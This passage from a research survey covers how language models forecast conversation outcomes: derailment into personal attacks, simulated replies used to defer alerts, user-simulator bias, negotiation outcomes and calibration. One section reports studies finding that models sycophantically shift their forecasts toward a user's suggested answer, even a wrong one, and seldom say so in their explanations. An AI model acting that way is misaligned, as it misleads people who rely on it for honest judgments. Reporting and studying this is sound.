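The procedure probably causes some of these false alarms. A model that answers only True or False gives no probability to compare with a threshold, and a single True flags the whole discussion. Olpadkar and colleagues reduced the problem slightly by ignoring the answer after the first comment. Asking for a probability and tuning the threshold might help more, since Gemma lost 3.6 points without tuning.

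The models' errors also suggest that they relied heavily on tone. They tended to miss disputes that started politely and slowly got worse, and they often flagged debates that were passionate but civil. For example, GPT-4o wrongly forecast an attack when Wikipedia editors debated whether screenshots of election polls were reliable enough to cite and one of them compared this to proving that Jesus was the son of God.

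### Disputes about software

People go to Wikipedia and ChangeMyView to argue, or at least expecting to. On GitHub, where programmers report bugs and propose changes to software, hostility often begins with frustration. In *Toxicity Ahead*, Imran, Zita and colleagues (2025) collected 159 GitHub threads that turned toxic and 207 that didn't. They counted a comment as toxic if it was rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make someone likely to leave, a broader category than personal attacks.

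They also marked the earlier comments in which the toxic threads began to go wrong. About 43 percent of those comments expressed bitter frustration, while only 6 percent contained insults. The most common trigger was code or a tool that didn't work. The first toxic comment typically came three comments after the first sign of trouble, and in 64 percent of threads it came within 24 hours. But in a quarter it took more than a week, so a moderator can't assume a tense thread is safe because it has gone quiet.

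Their forecasting method has two steps. First, a language model summarizes how the participants are treating each other. The summary covers their intentions, rhetorical tactics, changes in tone and the moments that raised tension, and leaves out all technical content. This matters on GitHub because programmers routinely write about killing processes and dumping data, which software that looks for hostile words can misclassify. Second, the model uses only the summary to estimate the probability that the thread will turn toxic. A maintainer can read the summary to see why a thread raised an alert, though the summary may be inaccurate.

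With a threshold of 0.3, the open model Qwen 2.5 32B had an F1 of 0.901. It missed 22 of the 159 toxic threads and wrongly flagged 8 of the 207 others. Llama 3.3 70B reached 0.852. CRAFT's best score was 0.580, which is worse than flagging every thread (0.606). Tone was the most useful part of the summaries. When the researchers removed the instruction to track it, Qwen's F1 fell to 0.831.

These results look far better than 71 percent accuracy, but the task was easier. The model made one forecast per toxic thread, just before the first toxic comment, so it never had to decide when to raise an alert and couldn't raise one too early. Imran and colleagues also removed 34 threads in which the toxicity came without warning. The civil threads were ordinary ones from the same software projects, and many probably involved no dispute, whereas every civil discussion on ChangeMyView is a debate.

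They also reported the threshold that worked best on the test threads, and the choice made a large difference. At 0.5 instead of 0.3, Qwen caught only 48 percent of the toxic threads. They later tried the method on a separate collection of 308 GitHub threads, which is a fairer test. With the threshold still at 0.3, Qwen's F1 was 0.797. It caught 55 of the 65 toxic threads and wrongly flagged 18 of the 243 others. That is still a good result, although Qwen again forecast only once per thread.

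Summaries are one way to make a forecaster less dependent on one site's vocabulary. Yuan and colleagues instead trained a forecaster to recognize speech acts, the things people do by saying something, such as complaining or apologizing. A large language model labels the training comments with what a listener would take them to mean. For example, it labeled a sarcastic comment that began "Yeah, you're right" as disagreeing and criticizing. A smaller model learns to predict these labels along with the outcome, and can then make forecasts without the large model.

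Using speech acts helped most when training data were scarce or came from another site. Yuan and colleagues trained models on Wikipedia and tested how well they ranked GitHub threads by risk. A standard RoBERTa model scored 42 and the version that relied most on speech acts scored 57, compared with 23 for random ranking. With nearly 12,000 ChangeMyView discussions to train on, however, standard RoBERTa did slightly better than the models that used speech acts.

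The thresholds transferred badly from one community to another. When the researchers trained models on GitHub and used them on ChangeMyView with the same thresholds, every model scored below random guessing, though they still ranked discussions somewhat better than chance. A community that uses a forecaster trained elsewhere therefore needs some labeled discussions of its own, at least to reset the threshold.

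### Room for improvement

The 71 percent score comes from a nine-billion-parameter model from 2024 and shouldn't be taken as a ceiling. The largest model in Tran and colleagues' comparison had 14 billion parameters, and they fine-tuned compressed versions of the language models because they had limited computing power. The models saw only the text, not who was speaking or who was replying to whom. Kim and colleagues still used Gemma2 9B as the state of the art in May 2026, and Olpadkar and colleagues' prompting experiments used models from 2024. None of these scores comes from the much stronger models released in 2026.

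Model size alone may not help much, though. In the prompting experiments, Llama 3.1 405B was less accurate than the 70B version on both datasets because it raised more false alarms. Kim and colleagues' volunteers were only about as accurate as Gemma.

Some attacks also can't be predicted from the text. Imran and colleagues judged that 34 of their 198 toxic threads, or 17 percent, turned toxic without any warning. If the same were true of ChangeMyView, a forecaster that caught all the remaining attacks and never raised a false alarm would be right about 91 percent of the time on balanced data. By this rough estimate, Gemma is 20 percentage points below the best possible score, but the real limit could be lower because moderators don't treat all rude comments alike.

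## Simulating the next replies, and deciding when to warn

Language models recognize an attack much more reliably than they predict one. In *Forecasting Conversation Derailments Through Generation*, Zhang, McKeown and Muresan (2025) trained BART, a small language model, on the Wikipedia discussions in two ways. When BART read a whole discussion, it judged correctly whether there had been an attack 95.5 percent of the time. When it read everything except the last comment, it predicted correctly whether an attack would follow 65.4 percent of the time. The researchers therefore had one model write several possible endings to the discussion, called simulated continuations, and used a classifier to check each one for an attack.

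### Forecasting by writing the ending

The researchers fine-tuned Mistral 7B, an open language model, to write the next comments in recorded discussions. An ordinary chatbot would be unsuitable because its safety training makes it unlikely to write insults. They then trained a classifier on three versions of each discussion, one with the real ending and two with simulated endings, all labeled with the real outcome. To forecast the outcome of a new discussion, they use Mistral to write five continuations, run the classifier on the discussion with each one attached, and take the majority prediction.

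In one example from ChangeMyView, one commenter tells another that they are out of their depth in physics and gets a sarcastic answer. Given only these comments, the classifier forecast no attack. Mistral then wrote a reply that began "Dude, calm down", and with this reply added, the classifier correctly forecast an attack.

On the Wikipedia discussions, simulation raised accuracy from 65.4 to 69.2 percent with BART as the classifier, and from 64.5 to 71.4 percent with Mistral. GPT-4o, prompted with four solved examples, reached 65.1 percent.

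The method did even better on Before Name Calling, a set of 2,582 four-comment exchanges from ChangeMyView, where it reached 93.8 percent. This test is easier because the last comment in each exchange either changed the original poster's view or was a personal attack, which leaves out ordinary disagreements where nobody is persuaded. Mistral got 90.4 percent without any simulation, a difference of nine exchanges in a test set of about 260.

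The 93.8 percent version also used labels from GPT-4o that described each comment as, for example, assertive or friendly. These labels raised the score by 0.7 points here but lowered it by 2.8 points on Wikipedia. They may be too unreliable to help much. Human checkers fully agreed with 70 percent of them, and the checkers' agreement with one another was only slightly better than chance.

More continuations help up to a point. Another version of the paper, *Forecasting Communication Derailments Through Conversation Generation* (2025), reports 68.5 percent accuracy on Wikipedia with one continuation, 70.2 with three and 71.4 with five. In the published version's tests on separate data, accuracy did not rise consistently between five and 15. A single continuation brings more than half of the improvement, although it can't represent a range of possible futures. Some of the benefit may come from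 training the classifier on extra, simulated endings rather than from reading them at test time. The experiments don't separate the two effects.

A bigger problem is that the method assumes the forecaster knows when the discussion is about to end, which Kim and colleagues call unrealistic. In the main test, the model read every comment but the last and predicted whether the last would be an attack. This assumption also makes the task easier, because half of the final comments in the dataset are attacks, a far higher share than among comments at any point in a discussion. When Mistral was given only the first two comments and the length of the discussion was left to the model, simulation lowered accuracy from 56.0 to 54.5 percent. With the first four comments, it raised accuracy from 61.9 to 62.5 percent. So the 71.4 percent is not comparable with the roughly 69 percent that Gemma2 9B scored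 on Wikipedia, where it had to make a forecast after every comment and one early false alarm counted as an error.

Kim and colleagues tried a version of the method without that assumption. They had a model write ten possible next replies, computed Gemma's forecast after each, and used either the average or the majority verdict. On ChangeMyView, accuracy was 70.2 percent with the average and 70.0 percent with the majority, slightly below the 70.9 percent Gemma scored on its own. They didn't retrain the classifier on simulated replies, so this wasn't a full replication.

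Probability theory gives a reason to expect little from averaging. If a forecaster's probabilities are exactly right, its current forecast equals the average of the forecasts it will make after the next reply, weighted by how likely each reply is. In the earlier example of a forecast about to move to 0.9 or 0.2, the average was the 0.55 it started from. Averaging can therefore improve a forecast only by correcting the forecaster's mistakes. The individual forecasts are still useful because they show how much the forecaster would learn by waiting.

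### How people decide when to warn

To see how people choose between warning and waiting, Kim and colleagues had their nine student volunteers play a game with ChangeMyView discussions. After each comment, the volunteers either raised an alert or revealed the next comment. They scored by raising an alert before an attack, or by reading a civil discussion to the end without raising one. After a warm-up, each volunteer played two rounds of ten discussions, half of which ended in an attack. Both rounds drew on the same 84 discussions, but no volunteer saw any of them twice.

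In the second round, the volunteers raised false alarms in 15.6 percent of the civil discussions, compared with 36.2 percent for Gemma on the same sample. They caught only 55.6 percent of the attacks, so their accuracy was 70 percent. In the first round, they had raised more false alarms (24.4 percent) and caught fewer attacks (48.9 percent). Kim and colleagues take this as a sign that people learn to avoid false alarms, but the volunteers read civil discussions only 45 times in each round, so the drop from 11 false alarms to seven could easily be luck. The gap between the volunteers and Gemma is less likely to be luck.

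The researchers conclude that people wait to raise an alert when they expect tension to pass, not because they are more cautious in general. Gemma's forecast averaged 0.61 when a volunteer raised an alert and 0.72 when Gemma did, which suggests that the volunteers were not waiting for stronger signs of trouble. The forecast fell with the next comment after 61 percent of Gemma's alerts, but after only 24 percent of the volunteers' alerts.

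These comparisons are weaker than they look, because both measure tension by Gemma's forecasts. Gemma can only raise an alert when its forecast is above the threshold, so the average forecast at its alerts was bound to be high. A noisy estimate that has just reached a high point also tends to fall back, whatever people say next. The volunteers never saw Gemma's forecasts, so they didn't time their alerts to these high points. A fairer comparison uses only Gemma's false alarms. Its forecast fell after 71.6 percent of them overall, and after 78.6 percent of those where a volunteer had chosen to wait. This supports the same conclusion, but the difference is small.

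### Waiting when recovery looks likely

Kim and colleagues built this kind of waiting into a rule. Let p be Gemma's forecast after the latest comment and T the usual threshold. If p is above T, a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B model writes ten possible next replies, and Gemma makes a new forecast after each. A simulated reply counts as calm if the new forecast is not above T. With c as the number of calm replies, the rule is:

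raise an alert if p > T and c ≤ 7; otherwise wait.

The program therefore holds back an alert only if at least eight replies are calm. It then waits for one more comment before applying the rule again.

The table shows how the rule worked during a discussion about whether people were trying to police Leonardo DiCaprio's dating life. The threshold was between 0.59 and 0.65.

| Comment | Forecast | Calm replies out of ten | Threshold alone | With the deferral rule |
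|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 10 | no alert | no alert |
| 2 | 0.59 | 0 | no alert | no alert |
| 3 | 0.65 | 9 | alert | wait |
| 4 | 0.50 | 7 | no alert | no alert |
| 5 | 0.59 | 9 | no alert | no alert |

In the third comment, someone asks, "So what is your opinion?" and wants to know whether the other person would forbid people from calling DiCaprio creepy. This sounds hostile, but in the fifth comment the same person explains that the question was sincere. The discussion stayed civil, so the deferral rule avoided a false alarm.

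The researchers suggest that simulations could also trigger an earlier alert, when the simulated replies look bad but the forecast is still below the threshold. Such a rule would have raised a false alarm here, because none of the ten replies simulated after the second comment was calm (second row).

The next table compares the rule with several alternatives on the enlarged ChangeMyView data. All figures are percentages, averaged over five training runs.

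| Method | Accuracy | False positive rate | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma with a threshold | 70.9 | 34.3 | 76.1 |
| Gemma with the deferral rule | 70.9 | 26.7 | 68.4 |
| Gemma with random deferral | 69.4 | 30.2 | 69.0 |
| Gemma with the best matching threshold | 70.0 | 26.7 | 66.8 |

Random deferral holds back alerts about as often as the rule, but without using the simulated replies. It missed nearly as many attacks as the rule while avoiding only about half as many false alarms, so the simulations contain useful information. Gemma's forecast fell after 83.5 percent of the moments when the rule held back an alert, compared with 55.3 percent of all moments when Gemma would have raised one.

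The last row is a harder test, comparing the rule with a higher threshold that the researchers chose from the test data itself to give the same false positive rate. Since raising the threshold removed just as many false alarms, most of the drop from 34.3 to 26.7 percent doesn't require simulation. The rule still caught 1.6 points more of the attacks. When the researchers varied the number of calm replies required, it was always 0.6 to 1.1 points more accurate than the matching threshold.

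Equal accuracy on balanced data also doesn't show the rule's benefit on a forum like the one imagined earlier, where only 50 of 1,000 threads derail. The rule would avoid about 72 of Gemma's false alarms there and miss about four more attacks, raising the share of correct alerts from about 10 to 12 percent. However, it would catch only about one more attack than the higher threshold would.

Moderators who want fewer false alarms can make the rule wait more readily. If two calm replies out of ten are enough to make it wait, the false positive rate falls to 16.8 percent, close to the volunteers' 15.6 percent, but the rule catches 51.3 percent of attacks, compared with the volunteers' 55.6 percent. On Wikipedia, the original rule reduced false alarms by much less and slightly lowered accuracy. A well-chosen threshold did better. This makes sense, because the Wikipedia data exclude most discussions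 that recover from rudeness.

The rule looks only one reply ahead, so it can miss an attack. In a discussion about God, someone told another person that their comment contributed nothing, and Gemma's forecast rose to 0.65. Nine of the ten simulated replies were calm, so the program waited. The real reply was a reworded comment that ended "There, that better?" None of the simulated replies had been sarcastic in this way, but the forecast fell to 0.47, in line with the simulations. The attack came two comments later, without the forecast rising above the threshold again.

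Kim and colleagues simulated only one reply ahead because the number of branches grows exponentially, and ten replies to each of ten replies already makes 100. But a program could instead write ten longer continuations without branching, much as Zhang, McKeown and Muresan did.

In the discussion about God, Gemma's forecast was 0.65 just before the ten simulated replies, and its forecasts after them averaged 0.50. If Gemma and the simulator were both accurate, these numbers should be about equal. Gemma may have overestimated the danger, or the simulated replies may have been too polite.

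Some evidence suggests that simulated replies are too polite. In one Wikipedia discussion, an editor deleted another editor's section on Kepler's third law. Most of the simulated replies said that no offense was taken, and several thanked the editor for the deletion. The section's real author conceded one point and disputed the rest. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) found a similar problem in customer service. AI agents succeeded 63.6 percent of the time with real people but up to 77.8 percent with simulated customers, who put up with the agents' errors and never expressed real frustration. An overly calm simulator would make the deferral rule wait too often.

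### When the simulator knows the ending

A simulator that writes more realistically can still have other faults. *Controllable User Simulation* (Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues, 2026) studies models that play the part of a user so that developers can test a chatbot without real people. To simulate a particular kind of user, developers commonly have a language model read each recorded conversation to the end and label it, for example as "easily frustrated", and then train the simulator to write the user's messages given that label. But the label partly depends on what the chatbot did later in the conversation, so the simulator has information about the future when it writes the early messages. This problem is called look-ahead bias.

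For example, a real shopper began by asking for fashionable winter boots and added preferences after seeing some options. A simulator trained this way generated an opening request for black, waterproof, durable, mid-calf boots that were good for heavy snow and cost under $150.

This bias can hide the difference between a good chatbot and a bad one. Suppose users buy item A 80 percent of the time when a chatbot recommends it, and item B 20 percent of the time. The recorded chatbot recommended each item half the time, so half of the recorded conversations ended in a purchase. A simulator trained with the labels "buys" and "doesn't buy" will play a buyer half the time. If developers test a chatbot that always recommends A, real users would buy 80 percent of the time, but simulated users would still buy only 50 percent. This is because their decision is set by the label before the chatbot writes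 anything.

Tennenholtz and colleagues prove a general version of this. For a given label, each chatbot message distorts the simulated probability of a conversation by the factor

P(label | conversation before the message) / P(label | conversation including the message),

where both probabilities come from the recorded conversations. In the example, the factor for recommending A to someone who buys is 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, which turns the true 80 percent into 50. If the label instead describes something fixed before the conversation, such as the user's patience, and the chatbot doesn't know it, the message doesn't change the label's probability and the factor is 1.

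They also measured the bias with four shoe-shopping chatbots that had different personalities. The table gives the percentage of conversations in which the user became frustrated.

| Chatbot | Real people | Simulator told "ends frustrated" | Simulator given low patience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry technical expert | 13.4 | 77.4 | 38.6 |
| Extremely terse assistant | 11.9 | 75.6 | 32.4 |
| Enthusiastic rambler | 8.9 | 75.2 | 14.6 |
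| Empathetic listener | 8.1 | 78.0 | 9.8 |

A simulator told that the user ends up frustrated produces frustration because it was instructed to, so it can't be used to find out which chatbot frustrates people. In the last column, the researchers instead specified the user's starting mood and how quickly bad answers would wear out their patience. Frustration then depended on the chatbot, and the four chatbots ranked in the same order as with real people. But the study had no separate group of impatient shoppers, so we can't tell from it whether 38.6 percent is realistic.

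In principle, developers could correct a biased simulator by giving more weight to simulated conversations that are likelier in reality. But the weights become less stable as conversations get longer. If the new chatbot differs from the recorded one enough to add a relative variance of at least η at every turn, the variance of the weights after T turns is at least

(1 + η)^T − 1.

With η = 0.125, this is 0.80 after five turns and 2.25 after ten. The researchers' estimate of the variance for a standard simulator facing unfamiliar chatbots rose from 0.24 after two turns to 5.14 after five. With a variance that high, a few conversations can dominate the result.

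Besides using only traits fixed in advance, they propose having the simulator infer the user's state of mind at each turn from the conversation so far, and giving it a description of the chatbot it will face. With both changes, the simulator kept the variance at 0.05 after five turns. With the terse assistant, it wrote 11.8 words per message, compared with 11.7 for real people and 25.4 for the standard simulator.

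The improvement was less complete on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Those conversations averaged 4.31 turns, compared with 7.37 for a standard simulator and 4.78 for one that inferred the user's state at each turn. But real users gradually refined their requests in 48.4 percent of conversations, while the improved simulator did so in 30.2 percent and the standard one in 28.7 percent. The paper's claim that its method "resolves these distortions" is therefore too strong.

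The simulator in the deferral rule receives no label describing the ending, so it avoids this form of look-ahead bias. Its task is also easier, because it only has to predict replies to comments that people really posted, not how Lee would have answered a politer message from Dana. Tennenholtz and colleagues assume that the chatbot chooses its messages using only the conversation so far. But people also act on moods and old quarrels that the transcript leaves out, so a simulator trained on their conversations lacks that information.

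*Hanging in the Balance* (Nguyen, Lee and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, 2025) encounters this problem in crisis counseling by text message. It uses simulated next messages and forecasts to find pivotal moments in a conversation. What counselors did at these moments was strongly related to how the conversations ended, but the study doesn't establish that their actions caused the endings. A program that chooses messages by trying them out on simulated people depends on that causal link.

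## Forecasting negotiations and group decisions

Negotiations are easier to forecast than personal attacks in one respect, because negotiators usually name prices as they talk, which narrows the possible results. *Exploring Early Prediction of Buyer-Seller Negotiation Outcomes* (Chawla, Lucas and colleagues, 2020) used the Craigslist negotiations to test how early a model could predict the final price.

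### Predicting the price

The models received the product category, the buyer's secret target price and the first 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 percent of the messages, with every price expressed as a share of the asking price. In one example, a seller listed a bicycle at $300 and the buyer hoped to pay $150. After two messages about how long the seller had owned it, a model based on BERT predicted a final price of $226. The buyer then offered $150, the seller answered with $225, and the prediction dropped to $197. They agreed on $200.

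The table shows how often each method came within 10 percent of the final price. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, here 100.

| Method | 20% seen | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking price × average discount | 56.7 | 56.7 | 56.7 | 56.7 | 56.7 |
| Random forest, prices and category | 65.8 | 66.3 | 74.8 | 86.0 | 87.6 |
| Random forest, also using language | 67.2 | 69.1 | 75.3 | 88.8 | 89.5 |
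| BERT | 66.6 | 67.9 | 73.9 | 91.4 | 92.4 |

The asking price alone predicted the final price to within 10 percent only 20.9 percent of the time. Multiplying it by the average ratio of final price to asking price raised this to 56.7 percent, without using any messages. Giving the model the first fifth of the conversation added only about ten percentage points. Most of the improvement came later, when many buyers and sellers had nearly agreed. In the bicycle example, the seller had already said "I can do $200" by the 80 percent mark, so the model could take the price from the text.

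Chawla and colleagues conclude that language features improve early predictions, but the gain 20 percent of the way through a negotiation was only 1.4 points. At that stage, the random forest's average error rose from $126 to $133 when it used language features. Dollar errors give more weight to expensive items such as cars, but the increase still makes the benefit doubtful.

To test how well language alone predicts the outcome, Heddaya and colleagues replaced every number in their spoken house negotiations with a placeholder and trained models to predict whether the price would end up above or below $230,000. The best model was right 63.1 percent of the time. Giving it more of the conversation did not clearly improve its accuracy, but a model given the offers became steadily more accurate. The test used only 119 negotiations, so the 63.1 percent has a margin of error of about nine percentage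 points.

Both studies left out failed negotiations, which made up about a quarter of the Craigslist data. Their models therefore predict the price assuming there is a deal, but Dana would also want to know whether Lee will walk away. The Craigslist models also require as input the fraction of the conversation completed so far, which nobody knows until the conversation ends.

### Getting a probability from a language model

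Sicilia and colleagues forecast whether an outcome will occur. Their test, FortUne Dial, has eight tasks. Two involve predicting personal attacks on Wikipedia and ChangeMyView, and the other six cover the donations, negotiations and formal decisions described earlier. They compared a model's token score (the probability it assigns to "yes") with a percentage it writes out.

Token scores did very badly at first. Llama-2 70B's had a Brier score of 0.661, far worse than the 0.25 it would have got by answering 50 percent every time. Its written percentages scored 0.250. The token scores were 49 percentage points too low on average, probably because a model can begin its answer with many words besides "yes" and "no", and each of them takes some probability away from "yes". The formula Tran and colleagues used for derailment avoids this problem by ignoring every word except "yes" and "no".

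Rescaling repairs much of the damage. It changes a forecast p into a new forecast p′ using

log(p′ / (1 − p′)) = (1/τ) × log(p / (1 − p)) − β.

A τ above 1 moves forecasts toward 0.5, and a positive β lowers them all. For example, with τ = 2 and β = 0, a forecast of 0.9 (odds of 9 to 1) becomes 0.75 (odds of 3 to 1). The researchers chose τ and β using about 250 conversations with known outcomes. The adjustment improved Llama's token score from 0.661 to 0.229 and the score for its written percentages from 0.250 to 0.220.

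They also fine-tuned smaller models. Training the token scores worked much as it did for derailment. Training models to write percentages was harder because the score depends on the number the words spell out, and ordinary training can't work backward through the conversion from words to a number. For these, they used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the model's answer gave to the actual outcome, which is a proper scoring rule.

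This training needs example answers to reward. The best ones came from grouping similar conversations and answering with the share of each group in which the outcome occurred.

In one Wikipedia discussion that ended in conflict, an editor was angry about a notice that someone had marked an article for deletion, and asked, "Do you like blaming me...". Llama-2 7B put the chance of a personal attack at 50 percent before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, the estimate was 72 percent with token scores and 64 percent with written percentages.

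*How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) also trained models with proper scoring rules as rewards, and tested several of these rewards on 965 general forecasting questions that weren't about conversations. Every trained version had a better Brier score and better calibration than the original model. Rewarding the Brier score produced the best Brier score, but rewarding the logarithmic score produced the best calibration.

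### Small gains over the base rate

GPT-4 was the best of the models that the researchers didn't fine-tune, but it needed help to do better than always predicting the base rate, the share of conversations in which the outcome occurs. The table shows its Brier scores, averaged over the tasks.

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, given only the conversation | 0.238 |
| GPT-4, also given a wrong base rate | 0.227 |
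| Constant forecast of the true base rate | about 0.226 |
| GPT-4, also given the true base rate | 0.218 |
| GPT-4, rescaled | 0.211 |
| GPT-4, given the true base rate and rescaled | 0.207 |

The last row is 8.5 percent better than the constant forecast, whose score can be calculated from the published skill scores. The paper also reports a 9.0 percent improvement, but measured against the wrong base rate that the researchers put in the prompt. A community that doesn't know how often its conversations end in a given way would therefore gain little from GPT-4's forecasts.

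The fine-tuned models did well against Llama-2 70B, which is ten times larger. The next table compares the Brier scores of the fine-tuned Llama-2 7B versions trained on the most data with those of the 70B model's written percentages. Differences are given as a percentage of the 70B model's score.

| Test conversations | Token score | Written percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Same kinds as in training, rescaled | +11.4 | −3.2 |
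| New kinds, rescaled | +3.7 | −3.4 |
| New kinds, wrong base rate, not rescaled | +0.7 | −2.3 |
| Hardest part of the previous test | −6.9 | +4.5 |

Token scores were better in most settings, but written percentages were better when the new conversations differed most from the training data. The written forecasts varied only half as much between conversations, so they separated likely deals from unlikely ones less well. Matching the 70B model was a modest achievement, because even with the true base rate that model was less than 3 percent better than a constant forecast.

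All of these scores are averages, so they don't show whether group decisions are harder to forecast than private deals. The two probably pose different problems. Editors in a deletion debate usually say whether they want to keep or delete the article, which is as informative as an offer in a negotiation, but Supreme Court justices mostly ask questions and vote later in private. GPT-4 and Llama 2 date from 2023, so current models may do better.

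### Why forecasts of bad endings were too low

Across all outcomes, GPT-4's forecasts were 1.1 percentage points too low on average. But for personal attacks, unhappy negotiators and refusals to donate, they were about 11 points too low, so if half of a set of conversations ended badly, its forecasts would average about 39 percent. Llama-2 70B's forecasts for the same outcomes were about 6 points too low.

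Sicilia and colleagues suggest that preference training may cause this optimism. In this training, people compare a model's answers, and developers adjust the model to produce more of the kind people prefer. If people dislike answers that predict conflict, the model may learn to predict conflict less often.

The evidence for this is weak. Llama-2 7B also went through preference training, but its forecasts of bad outcomes were only 0.4 points too low. Zephyr 7B, which learned partly from larger models, was 10.6 points too low and may have picked up the bias from them. Another possible explanation is that personal attacks are rare on real forums but end half of the conversations in these datasets. A model that predicted attacks at the rate found on real forums would therefore underestimate them in the test. Some of the prompts gave the base rate, which should have reduced this effect but may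 not have removed it.

A direct test would compare the same model's forecasts of the same conversations before and after preference training, with the true base rate in the prompt. It could also include a positive and a negative version of each question, for example whether both campsite neighbors will be happy and whether either will be unhappy. If the conjecture is right, preference training should lower the forecasts for bad outcomes, but not for equally common neutral ones such as the deletion of an article.

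*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) reports the closest existing test. It compared 120 pairs of open models, each pairing a base model with a version given further training, typically including preference training. The models predicted 10,050 decisions that people had made in multi-round games, such as whether to accept an offer. The base model predicted better in 213 of 235 comparisons.

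In the first round, however, the versions with further training did better, winning 61 to 32 in one bargaining game. They also won 57 to 14 in games with only one round. Shapira and colleagues conclude that the training makes models expect people to behave in ways others would approve of. This works when people have no history with each other, but less well once they start to bluff or retaliate.

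That is consistent with the conjecture about optimism but doesn't confirm it. The study scored predictions by their correlation with people's decisions, which wouldn't change if every forecast were 11 points lower. It also compared models before and after all of their further training, so it can't isolate the effect of preference training.

### What the speakers believe

Besides the outcome, a mediator might want to know how sure the speakers are of their own views. In *Evaluating Theory of (an uncertain) Mind*, Sicilia and Alikhani (2024) asked language models to estimate this certainty in campsite negotiations, video calls between strangers and conversations with a booking assistant. For example, the models estimated how sure a negotiator was of being satisfied with the deal. The researchers compared these estimates with speakers' own ratings after the conversation or, for the bookings,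 with ratings from crowdworkers.

The raw estimates were off by 45 percentage points on average. Rescaling them using 100 examples reduced the error to 22 points, but the rescaled estimates explained only 1.5 percent of the variance on average and 7.5 percent at best. With about 800 examples, they still explained only 2.1 percent on average, but 12.5 percent at best.

People find this difficult too. In the video calls, human guesses, after rescaling, explained 2.7 percent of the variance in how much one stranger liked the other, and the best model explained 2.3 percent.

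Sicilia and Alikhani also had models estimate "false uncertainty", the difference between how likely a speaker thinks something is and its true probability. If Lee is 90 percent sure that Dana likes him and the true probability is 60 percent, his false uncertainty is 30 percentage points. A mediator could use accurate estimates to find misunderstandings worth correcting, but even the best method explained only 0.3 percent of the variance on average.

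### When the user suggests an answer

The person asking for a forecast can also influence it through sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user even when the user is wrong. Sicilia, Inan and Alikhani (2024) tested this in *Accounting for Sycophancy in Language Model Uncertainty Estimation*, using 800 conversations with emotional outcomes, such as attacks and donations. They asked models whether the outcome would occur, sometimes adding a user's suggested answer. The table shows how the suggestions changed accuracy, in percentage points.

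| Model | Wrong suggestion | Correct suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −45 | +31 |
| Mistral 7B | −39 | +42 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | −38 | +29 |
| Qwen2 72B | −21 | +18 |

On factual questions, wrong suggestions lowered accuracy by only 7 to 20 points. The researchers suspect that forecasts are easier to sway because even a perfect reader of the conversation couldn't be certain of the outcome. Wrong suggestions did only slightly less damage when users admitted doubt. Qwen2's accuracy fell by 17 points when users said they were 20 percent sure, compared with 20 points when they said they were 80 percent sure.

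The models also estimated the probability that their answers were right. After rescaling, these estimates had better Brier scores when users made suggestions than when they didn't, which Sicilia and colleagues call promising. But if wrong suggestions make most answers wrong, a constant low estimate will score well without identifying the few correct answers. Skill scores, which account for this, ranged from about −0.6 to 1.0 percent across three ways of measuring the models' confidence, even when users' confidence was well calibrated.

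To remedy this, the researchers rescaled the estimates differently depending on whether the user had made a suggestion and how confident the user claimed to be. This raised the best skill score from 1.0 to 5.0 percent when users were well calibrated, but lowered it from 0.9 to 0.2 percent when they weren't.

Only 1.5 percent of the models' explanations mentioned the suggestion, so they were little help. If Lee says he expects a deal and the model agrees, he can't tell whether its forecast comes from Dana's messages or from his remark. Lee would be safer getting the model's forecast before he gives an opinion.

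### Disputes, and negotiations between AI agents

Disputes fail more often than ordinary negotiations. About 18 percent of the simulated buyer-seller disputes in *KODIS* (2025) ended with one side walking away, while only 3.5 percent of the CaSiNo campsite negotiations ended without a deal. A model could hardly improve on a constant forecast of 3.5 percent for CaSiNo, which would have a Brier score of 0.034, whereas a constant forecast of 18 percent for KODIS would score 0.148.

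Anger appears to be an early sign of failure. In the KODIS disputes that failed, sellers responded to buyers' anger with anger, and the buyers then became angrier. *Emotionally-Aware Agents for Dispute Resolution* (2025) found that expressed emotions in failed and settled disputes began to diverge almost immediately after the first round. But its outcome predictions used emotions from the whole dispute, so they don't show how accurate an early forecast would be.

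*Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026) describes a system for preparing people to negotiate that also tracks emotion. In a dispute between roommates, a language model rates each message from one to five on qualities such as frustration, trust in the mediator and confidence in the outcome. A forecast could use these ratings, but they aren't probabilities of a settlement.

AI agents now negotiate with each other too, and a buyer's agent may know nothing about how the seller's agent works. In *Predicting Decisions of AI Agents from Limited Interaction through Text-Tabular Modeling*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) predicted whether an unfamiliar agent would accept the current offer. They trained their system on games between 13 language models and tested it on 91 agents that students had built for a competition.

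In their method, a small language model reads the game so far. The researchers discard its answer and use only the numbers it computes internally while producing that answer. A second model combines these numbers with the offers and with examples of the agent's earlier games.

The researchers measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen accepted offer gets a higher forecast than a randomly chosen rejected one. Guessing scores 0.5. With 16 earlier games as examples, the best versions of the new method scored 0.83 when agents were dividing a sum of money and 0.85 when they were negotiating a price. The much larger Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.77 and 0.79 when asked directly for a prediction. Without earlier games, Gemini did no better than guessing on the price negotiations, while the best version of the new method scored 0.81.

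The offers mattered most here as well. Removing the structured information about the game, including the offers, lowered one version's score on price negotiations from 0.83 to 0.62. The method can also predict the next offer, with a typical error of $473 when agents were dividing $10,000, compared with $552 without the small model's internal activity. All of these are forecasts of an agent's next move, and accuracy there doesn't guarantee a good prediction of the final deal.

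*Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations* (2026) relates opening moves to final results. In its games, one agent holds a sum of money and another tries to persuade it to give some away. The holder gave away nothing in 47 percent of games and everything in 11 percent. When its first concession was $5 or less, it eventually gave away everything only 4 percent of the time.

Agents that usually refused on the first turn also lost less overall, but first-turn refusals predicted losses only roughly. Predictions of an agent's average losses, based on the other 14 agents, were off by an average of 14.6 percent of the money. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for instance, refused on only 27 percent of first turns but gave away just 10.8 percent of the money overall.

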